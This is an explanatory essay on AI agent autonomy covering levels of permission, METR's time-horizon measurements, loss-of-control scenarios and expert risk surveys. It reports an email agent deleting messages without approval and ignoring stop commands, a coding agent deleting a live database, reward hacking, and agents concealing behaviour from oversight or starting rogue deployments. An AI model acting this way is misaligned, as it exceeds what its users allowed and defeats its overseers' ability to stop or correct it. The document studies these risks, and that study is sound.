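# Is AI autonomy a distant prospect or a near-term risk, and how thin is the line between its benefits and harms?

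## What does it mean for an AI system to be autonomous?

An autonomous AI system acts for some time without a person directing or approving each step. Autonomy became a practical matter for most people when companies began to build agents on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Agents now write software, search the web, answer customers and handle email, some of them for hours at a time. Researchers disagree about how soon such systems could become seriously dangerous, partly because they differ on facts and forecasts, and partly because people use the word "autonomy" for several properties that need not occur together.

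### How a model becomes an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox or delete a message. To turn it into an agent, a developer writes a surrounding program, called a harness, that offers the model a set of tools and carries out the tool requests the model produces.

Suppose a user wants to archive the newsletters in a mailbox, flag anything from a client and delete the junk. The harness sends the model that request and a list of tools for opening, archiving, flagging and deleting messages. The model responds with a short piece of text that names a tool and a message. The harness opens the message, adds its contents to a running record of the session, and sends the whole record back. The message is a newsletter, so the model responds with a call to the archive tool. This cycle of observing, deciding and acting repeats until the model replies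 without calling a tool. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the version of this loop in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software.

The running record is the agent's memory, and it is a weak point because a model can take in only so much text at once. The loop therefore needs ways to manage the record, some of which OpenAI worked out only after users reported bugs, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026). One common method is compaction. When the record grows too long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, and the model loses whatever the summary leaves out.

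Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, to her email with the instruction "Confirm before acting". It had behaved on a small test mailbox, but in February 2026 it began deleting messages from her far larger real one without asking. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. Her explanation, recorded in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), is that compaction had dropped the instruction. The story rests on Yue's own account, but the mechanism it describes is ordinary.

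No standard definition of "agent" exists. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the confusion to the 1970s and notes that leading companies still emphasise different things. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition requires the model to direct its own process and tool use. The mailbox sorter satisfies both. For most purposes their common core is enough: an agent is an AI model with tools and a goal, which chooses and carries out its own steps in a loop. "Chooses" is shorthand for a computation. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 commercial agents, specifies that "autonomy" means automation without a human in the loop, not "independent volition".

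### Ability, permission and independence

Calling an AI agent autonomous can mean that it is able to finish a long task alone. Researchers often measure this ability by the agent's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. Autonomy can also mean that people permit the agent to act without approval. A third meaning is independence, where the agent keeps acting when somebody tries to redirect or stop it.

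An AI system can be capable without being autonomous. For example, a model could be able to sort ten thousand messages without a mistake, but if its harness waits for a click before every action and halts on command, the agent does nothing on its own, even though the model is as capable as before.

A system can just as easily have permission to act unsupervised but little ability. A mail rule that deletes every message containing the word "unsubscribe" may run for years without anyone checking it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent whose only tool is a calculator and which does sums all day in the background of an application without any supervision.

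Yue's agent came close to having independence without the other two. It was doing the job badly, its user had told it not to act without approval, and it carried on through repeated commands to stop. It could do all this without wanting anything. The case also shows that permission has two layers, which are what the software technically lets an agent do and what the operator has said it may do. OpenClaw had been able to delete all along, and the only restriction was a sentence in its memory.

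Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions with the company's models, illustrates the gap between what AI systems can do and what they are allowed to do. In Claude Code, its programming agent, the median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of stretches lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026, nearly double the figure for October 2025. The evaluation group METR estimated that the Claude model of the time could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Anthropic concluded that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise, and called the difference a "deployment overhang".

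Subtracting one figure from the other does not establish this, since five hours is how long a person would need and 45 minutes is how long the model ran. The steady growth of the longest runs across model releases is better evidence, because a change in ability alone should have produced jumps. Users were apparently extending more trust to models they already had.

Arguments over whether autonomy is near or distant often mix up these senses. Autonomy as permission already exists. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found that some browser agents on public sale, including Perplexity's Comet, gave users no way to take part once a task had begun. On ability, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research with over 100 expert contributors, judged in February that agents could not yet work alone for as long as a serious loss of human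 control would require.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes closest to assessing independence directly. METR examined whether the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It thought the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not highly robust ones, and it expected the robustness they could plausibly achieve to increase substantially within months. In the spring of 2026, people who considered autonomy a present fact and people who considered it a distant prospect could both have accepted all of these findings.

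### Five levels of permission

Engineers have long graded machines by how much they leave to the operator. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for undersea remote operation, and the car industry has its own levels of driving automation. Feng, McDonald and Zhang adapted the idea to AI agents. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement, so they name their five levels after what the user still does. The last column below applies these levels to the mailbox.

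| Level | User's role | Who plans | What the user can still do | Mailbox agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user | Direct everything; the agent helps on request | Summarises a thread when the user clicks a button |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Edit the plan, divide the work, take over at any time | Sorts newsletters while the user deals with clients |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, with advice | Comment, pause, request changes | Asks which senders matter, then sorts |
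| 4 | Approver | The agent | Clear obstacles, approve or refuse consequential actions | Sorts alone, asks before deleting |
| 5 | Observer | The agent | Read the logs, use an emergency off-switch | Sorts and deletes alone |

The difference between the user as consultant (level 3) and the user as approver (level 4) is smaller than it looks. In the paper's running example, an agent researches and writes a report on the use of generative AI in the United States. At level 3, the agent may ask the user what the report should look like, while at level 4 it has already picked a format and asks the user to approve or reject it.

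Their main claim is that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. They describe the same agent at all five levels, keeping the model, tools, environment and request fixed. A developer might hold a very capable agent at level 1 because the work is high-stakes or the user is trying to learn a skill. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for closed environments, where the agent's actions cannot reach the outside world, and for tasks so complex that human intervention makes the result worse.

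This seems right as an account of what developers are free to choose, and it matters for any forecast because autonomy can rise through a product decision, with no advance in the underlying model. Autonomy is harder to separate from ability when measuring it, because the proposed test reflects both ability and design. The test first runs an agent with no help, then adds user involvement round by round until the agent reaches a set success rate. A weak agent that its developer built to run alone would fail the first round and be assigned a lower level, or none.

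An agent may also not stay at its intended level in use. Feng, McDonald and Zhang worry that approvers will drift into rubber-stamping, and that an agent may not recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval. Yue intended her agent to run at level 4, but she had set that level with an instruction in the agent's memory, and it no longer applied once compaction removed the instruction. If the harness itself had blocked the delete tool until she clicked to approve, compaction could not have removed the check.

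Staufer and colleagues applied the scale to real products and found that chat assistants mostly operated at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 to 5. Once deployed, agents that businesses build for their own workflows often ran at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an event such as an incoming email and working without human involvement. A single product can span much of the range: ChatGPT answers questions and takes actions on websites in the same chat window, so a user may not expect a request to have real-world consequences.

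No level on this scale describes an independent agent, since even a level 5 agent has a working off-switch. Of the 30 products in the index, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, but four that could run autonomously did not.

### Loss of control

A single act outside what the operator has allowed is a breach. The deletions in Yue's mailbox were a breach, and Yue regained control by running to another computer. Loss of control is something much larger. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly.

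Other definitions of loss of control set different thresholds. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares a range of them and finds no consensus on how capable the system must be or whether recovery must be impossible. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, for instance, includes any system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators", which, read literally, includes the mailbox case. The playbook proposes three degrees instead. A deviation does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent, with human extinction as the example. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report* covers strict loss and roughly the more severe part of bounded loss. Estimates of the probability of "loss of control"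 are hard to compare when people don't say which definition they are using.

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions that would all have to hold, one of which is sufficient capability. The system would need to be able to conceal its behaviour from oversight (the people and tools that watch an agent and can stop it), plan and act in complex surroundings, and block attempts to regain control. Experts do not agree on the exact mix of abilities required.

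The system would also need a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully. Someone might build or instruct it to do so, but the more common worry is misalignment, a tendency to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Stix and colleagues take a broader view, allowing that a malfunction alone could trigger a loss of control in a system with no misaligned goal. Yue's agent is a small-scale example of this, and it suggests that a "propensity" need not involve anything like a motive.

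The remaining condition is a deployment that gives the system its opportunity, which Bengio and colleagues break down into three factors:

- criticality, or how important the systems are that the agent touches, from a private mailbox up to an energy grid
- access, meaning the channels through which it can affect the world, such as an internet connection or cloud computing
- permissions, its authorisations to take particular actions, such as running code, moving money or contacting other systems

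An agent with access to cloud computing could in principle set up new machines and copy itself onto them. A customer-service chatbot has no such access, so it couldn't do this however capable its model is. METR's assessment of rogue deployments makes much the same distinction, using the terms means, motive and opportunity.

People have the most direct say over deployment. Stix and colleagues build their practical advice around it because researchers still understand capabilities and propensities poorly, while an operator can decide today to give an agent only the permissions its task requires. Deployment is also the condition that companies can relax for commercial reasons without changing the model.

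### Sudden loss and gradual dependence

Active scenarios, in which a system undermines the measures meant to contain it, get the most attention. They could unfold at different speeds, but they involve a point at which somebody tries to stop the system and fails. Bengio and colleagues distinguish them from passive loss of control, where AI spreads so widely through decisions and institutions that people rely on it too heavily to steer it.

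People can lose control of an AI system even if it never resists them. Suppose a company's AI agents have answered all of its customer mail for five years. The off-switch still works, but the staff who knew the customers have left, and using it would close the business. Control has become extremely hard to regain, and nobody could say exactly when it was lost. Gradual dependence requires much less of the system than a sudden loss of control does. The system only has to be reliable enough that people keep handing work over, without any deception or skill at evading shutdown.

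*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further. It ties control to setting and achieving goals, and concludes that people can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability across the board), and that this has long been possible. This is useful because it corrects the picture of loss of control as a single dramatic escape, but the definition is so wide that it risks including a good deal of ordinary software.

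Anthropic's data on Claude Code provide limited evidence of how dependence might begin. New users had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from checking each step in advance to intervening when something looked wrong. This is still supervision, but it depends on the user watching and being able to tell when the work has gone wrong. Most people in this sample were using the tool to write software.

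## How much can AI agents do without help today?

Software is also the field where researchers have measured agents' unaided ability most carefully. By November 2026 the best agents could finish some software tasks that would take a skilled person a working week. It is much less clear how often they succeed at tasks that long, or how well the results carry over to ordinary work.

### How METR measures a time horizon

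The standard measure is the time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues (2025) at METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The set it released in January 2026 contains 228 tasks, which take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can check whether it was done successfully.

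METR then finds out how long the tasks take people, using a method described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For example, times of two hours and eight hours give four hours rather than five. Where METR has no reliable human time, it usually uses an expert's estimate.

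Next, an agent attempts every task six to eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR's staff check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where an agent scores well through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

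Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Because the curve uses logarithms, going from one hour to two counts as the same increase in difficulty as going from ten hours to twenty. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. Rearranging the formula gives the task length at which the agent should succeed with any chosen probability $p$:

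$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For the 80% horizon, the bracket equals one quarter. If $\beta$ is small, the curve is shallow and the 80% horizon is far below the 50% horizon.

The time horizon measures how hard a task is, though people often misread it as the length of time an agent can run alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success can also vary between tasks that are all about as long as its 50% horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours on METR's original set of tasks. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human comparison is with somebody new to the work, such as a freelancer on the first day, and an employee who already knew the project might finish much sooner.

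### The latest measurements

The table gives 50% horizons for six models, with METR's confidence intervals. The first five rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The last row is the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that Cotra reported in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
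| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

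The growth is clear even with intervals this wide. Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Less than two months later, she called her forecasts for software much too conservative.

It is clearer that AI agents' time horizons are growing than how fast. METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. Part of the difference between these estimates came from a change in the tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed.

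METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added tasks that METR estimated would take people far longer than those in the original set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The one-week figure presumably means that models succeed at such tasks about half the time.

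### Why the tests become unreliable above 16 hours

In May 2026, when METR first listed results for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it added a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, mainly because too few of them were long. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had measured how long humans took for just five of those. No task took longer than 30 hours, so the upper bound for Opus 4.6 in the table is more than twice the length of the longest task.

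METR estimates the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50%, called its 50% horizon, by fitting a curve to its results on tasks of different lengths. This requires some tasks that the agent usually completes and some that it usually fails. A very capable agent fails so few that the estimate depends heavily on its results on much shorter tasks. METR (2026) tested this by altering the data for Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve, and a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length.

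A few tasks can also change the result a lot. About 15% of the tasks are public, and excluding them cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a few machine-learning problems on which the model did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR it had not trained the model on these problems, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR suspects the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result.

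The human times are another source of error. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Errors this large inflate the longest horizons, because the tasks that look longest are disproportionately those whose length someone overestimated. A rough correction lowers the horizon for Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of the correction.

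Other corrections raise the estimated horizons. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, correcting for that could change the doubling time too, but this can't be tested without more data from METR. On present evidence, though, the trend is much more robust than any single horizon estimate.

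Treating each doubling as an equal step has another problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI models than two-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases, so some of the early growth was easier to achieve than it looked. The criticism applies less to recent models, because above half an hour the relation between difficulty and human time is close to what METR assumes.

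### The same curve at higher success rates

Most people would want better than even odds before leaving an agent alone with something important. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which its March analysis implies is about 1 hour 10 minutes for Opus 4.6. Reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve can as much as double 80% horizons, so an hour and a half would also be defensible.

If an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours (a value that keeps the arithmetic simple), its horizon is just under 9 minutes for 95% success and 44 seconds for 99% success. The 80% horizon is one eighth of the 50% horizon, so $(1/4)^{1/\beta} = 1/8$, which gives $1/\beta = 1.5$. For 95% success, the bracket in the formula is $1/19$, and $19^{1.5}$ is about 83, so the horizon is 12 hours divided by 83. The 99% horizon comes from the same steps with a bracket of $1/99$.

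| Chance of success | 12-hour and 1.5-hour horizons | 12-hour and 1-hour-10-minute horizons |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour 30 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 90% | 27 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 9 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 44 seconds | 19 seconds |

The last three rows are extrapolations, not METR measurements. METR gives no 99% horizon because an accurate one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort it. The logistic curve also fits badly at this end because it predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, which real models sometimes fail. The 95% figures fall between two and 30 minutes, a range where Fithian found that task length makes little difference to difficulty, so a small error in the success rate could change a 9-minute estimate to 3 or 25 minutes.

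People who think dangerous autonomy is near can point to the curve's 12-hour horizon and short doubling time, while sceptics can point out that the same agent is dependable for less than a minute. Which figure matters depends on the consequences of failure. A 50% success rate is very useful to a programmer with good automatic tests, who can discard a failed attempt and run the agent again. It may also be very useful to an attacker, who needs to get into a system only once. An agent that pays invoices must be far more reliable, because most businesses would not tolerate one bad payment in twenty. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow at a similar pace to the others, so the short horizons at the bottom of the table should lengthen too.

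### Test tasks and everyday work

METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work, which usually involves other people, background knowledge and results that no program can score. In earlier studies, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they did substantially worse when assessors judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely cause is how developers train them. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works well in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answer. It is much harder to apply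 to questions such as which research direction to pursue, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

Some AI companies have begun to publish figures on their own staff's use of agents. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not specify how often the system has to succeed. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), by November OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of the research tasks from staff that would take a person two to four hours. On real research at OpenAI, then, agents succeed about half the time on tasks that would take a person a few hours, while on METR's tasks they succeed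 about half the time on those that would take a person about a week.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the comparison at 80% success and finds a much wider gap. His ratios imply an internal horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He compares these with 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Naam derived the 26.7 hours by converting scores on a general index of AI capability into time horizons; METR did not measure it. When he matches the estimate to the models the companies were actually using, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

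Some of the remaining gap may come from the choice of tasks. A researcher can easily, and unknowingly, give an agent a problem that has no solution, while METR removes tasks that fail its quality checks. But this seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than thirtyfold. Time horizons are good evidence of how fast agents are improving at work that a computer can check, but an employer who used them to forecast what an agent will do unaided in the office would expect too much.

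### Large projects with little supervision

Agents have nevertheless completed projects far larger than anything in METR's tests. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, had about 535,000 lines of code in a programming language called Zig. Its developer, Jarred Sumner, describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) how Claude converted it to another language, Rust, in 11 days under one engineer's supervision. Nobody could have read all the code at that speed, almost 49,000 lines a day, so the engineer must have relied largely on automatic checks.

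GitHub, which hosts software projects, used agents to rebuild the program that runs its Copilot agent, producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that one engineer directed most of the work with a team's support. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000, excluding salaries, and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

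The third case comes from mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no three positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than two. Mathematicians proved it in the 1990s, but the proof is long and difficult, and nobody had written a complete version in a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic published one in September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher.

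GitHub's estimate does not show that agents now have a time horizon of a year or two. METR counts a task as long only if nobody could trivially split it into independent pieces, so a thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The files in a large program and the intermediate results in a long proof depend on one another, so fitting them together takes skill, but many agents can still work on them at once.

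People had also done much of the hardest thinking beforehand. Engineers had designed the programs, and mathematicians had discovered a proof of the theorem. In each case somebody chose the goal, and there was an unusually clear test of success. An engineer can compare a converted program's behaviour with the original's, and proof-checking software rejects any step that does not follow. People still had to make sure that the tests covered what users needed and that the formal statement correctly expressed Fermat's theorem. These projects are strong evidence that a few people can now direct an enormous amount of checkable work, but much weaker evidence that an agent could decide what is worth doing or notice a bad plan when every test is passing.

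### How much freedom users give agents

Few people use agents this way. Most uninterrupted stretches of work in Anthropic's data on Claude Code lasted less than a minute, and Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than users gave them.

This gap is smaller than it looks because, as METR observed, agents work several times faster than people. The longest tasks that Anthropic's model could complete half the time would take a person about five hours. An agent six times as fast would need 50 minutes, which is about how long the longest stretches lasted. The most permissive users may therefore have been giving their agents nearly as much freedom as the agents could use. For the typical user the gap is still large, though many of those short stretches may have come from small requests.

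In a more recent account, published in September, OpenAI describes its researchers using coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once, and handing them increasingly complex tasks. Someone running several agents cannot follow each one step by step, so people who work this way increasingly check results afterwards. OpenAI's staff still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. They are also unusually good at spotting when an agent's work has gone wrong, so their habits are a poor guide to how much freedom a bank or a hospital could safely allow.

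## How far apart are the experts, and what do they disagree about?

Few experts dispute that agents are improving, but they disagree widely about where this will lead. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider a loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention given how severe it could be. Some consider even human extinction plausible. Policymakers therefore have to prepare for a risk whose likelihood, nature and timing are, in the report's words, "unusually ambiguous".

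Experts disagree mainly about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. Some sceptics argue that AI systems will never develop the abilities that a loss of control requires. Others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time, so they can accept even the fastest forecasts of progress without expecting a catastrophe.

Moderate differences on each point can produce a very large difference in the overall estimate, because all the conditions have to hold. Suppose one expert gives an 80% chance that AI systems will become capable enough by some date, a 50% chance that such systems would have a harmful propensity, and a 50% chance that people would then deploy them where they could do damage. The chance of all three is 20%. A second expert, who says 40%, 10% and 10%, gets 0.4%, fifty times lower. These numbers are invented, but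 experts could easily differ by this much on questions with so little data.

Bengio and colleagues give no probability of their own. Their senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have long warned about losing control of AI. Arvind Narayanan, another senior adviser, and Sayash Kapoor, one of the report's writers, argue that AI is a "normal technology". That group would have been unlikely to agree on a number. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls assessing loss-of-control risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

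### A survey of 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries for probabilities. Each expert had at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to AI risk research. Of those who named an employer, about two-thirds worked at universities or other research organisations, and only nine worked at frontier AI companies. The team could track responses to direct invitations and referrals, and 163 of the 826 people contacted in those ways (20%) completed the survey. The other participants volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks.

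The study used the Delphi method, which collects opinions in rounds so that people can learn from each other's reasoning without knowing whose it is. In September 2025 the experts gave their ratings and, if they wished, their reasons. In October they saw the spread of everyone's ratings, read the anonymous reasons and could revise their own answers. They did the same in November, and 214 completed all three rounds.

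Each expert rated only the risks they knew about from a list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or similarly large harm to something like democracy or privacy. The table shows the average chance of a catastrophe from the risks most closely related to autonomy, first if companies and governments carry on as they are, and then if they take cost-effective precautions.

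| Risk | What it covers | Existing practices | With precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Abilities such as deception, hacking and self-proliferation, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident | 21.5% | 12% |
| Misalignment | AI systems acting against human goals or values | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | Companies or states racing to deploy AI and releasing unsafe systems | 16.6% | 7% |

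Dangerous capabilities had an average severity score of 3.49 out of 5, level with competitive dynamics and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list.

These figures are high, but they don't measure the chance of losing control, because a $100 billion loss would count as a catastrophe even if people stayed in charge. With precautions in place, the experts gave environmental harm from AI the same chance of being catastrophic as dangerous capabilities, 12%, so some of them may have had a fairly undramatic catastrophe in mind. The study also can't show when experts expect the harm, because they gave estimates for only one five-year period.

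The experts differed most over how much probability to give the worst outcomes. Their written comments on misalignment suggest that some of this disagreement is about what counts as a goal. One participant thought any harm would come from "human values imprinted into the model, not because AI has its own goals". Another thought this definition of a goal was too human, and gave the example of a coding agent that deletes part of a live database while working through a checklist it wrote itself. In that participant's view, the agent was pursuing a goal that conflicted with a human one. The two could agree about what the agent did and still give different ratings to "AI pursuing its own goals".

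### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a separate panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces the project, known as LEAP, which compares computer scientists, economists and technologists with the general public. The panel also includes about 60 superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that in May and June 2026 the median expert on the panel gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70% and the public 35%. Experts thought that if such an event happened, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two expert figures gives roughly a 15% chance of one by then.

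That is lower than the 21.5% that Saeri and colleagues report for dangerous capabilities alone, even though killing 50 people is a far lower threshold than killing a million. Part of the reason is that they report averages, which a few very high estimates can pull up, while the LEAP figures are medians. Their definition of catastrophe also included harm to rights and democracy. Who took part probably matters too. As Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their peers, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than superforecasters do.

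The LEAP panel gave much lower odds of a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The median expert's estimate that AI would cause one depended heavily on how fast AI improves:

| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

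Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would first frighten governments into protective action. Two people who agree about how capable AI will be in 2030 can therefore still disagree about the danger if they expect different responses from governments.

An older survey is still widely cited. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and 1,321 of them answered a question about the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5% and the average as 16.2%. The question had no deadline, and researchers answered it before agents were of much practical use, so the results are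 best read as a record of what they thought then. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject answered a similar question more than two years later. Their median answer was between 40% and 60%, but this mostly reflects the kind of people who attend such events.

### How wording changes the answers

The same 2023 survey asked when machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Researchers gave this an even chance by 2047, 13 years sooner than in a similar 2022 survey. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, the median date differed by more than 69 years when the question was about "full automation of labor" instead. Some gap makes sense, since full automation covers all professions rather than most, but 69 years is hard to explain without the change in wording.

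*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes a subtler problem with an early LEAP question, which asked what percentage of panel members would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The institute first reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress, and later corrected its text. Suppose an expert sees a 30% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to say progress was rapid if it was and 10% to say so if it wasn't. The most likely vote is then 10%, although the expert's probability of rapid progress is 30%.

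Whether a forecast counts as having come true also depends on its wording. In the June survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this, because Anthropic had already released the models.

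### Forecasts of different events

Many public forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that by AGI Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities.

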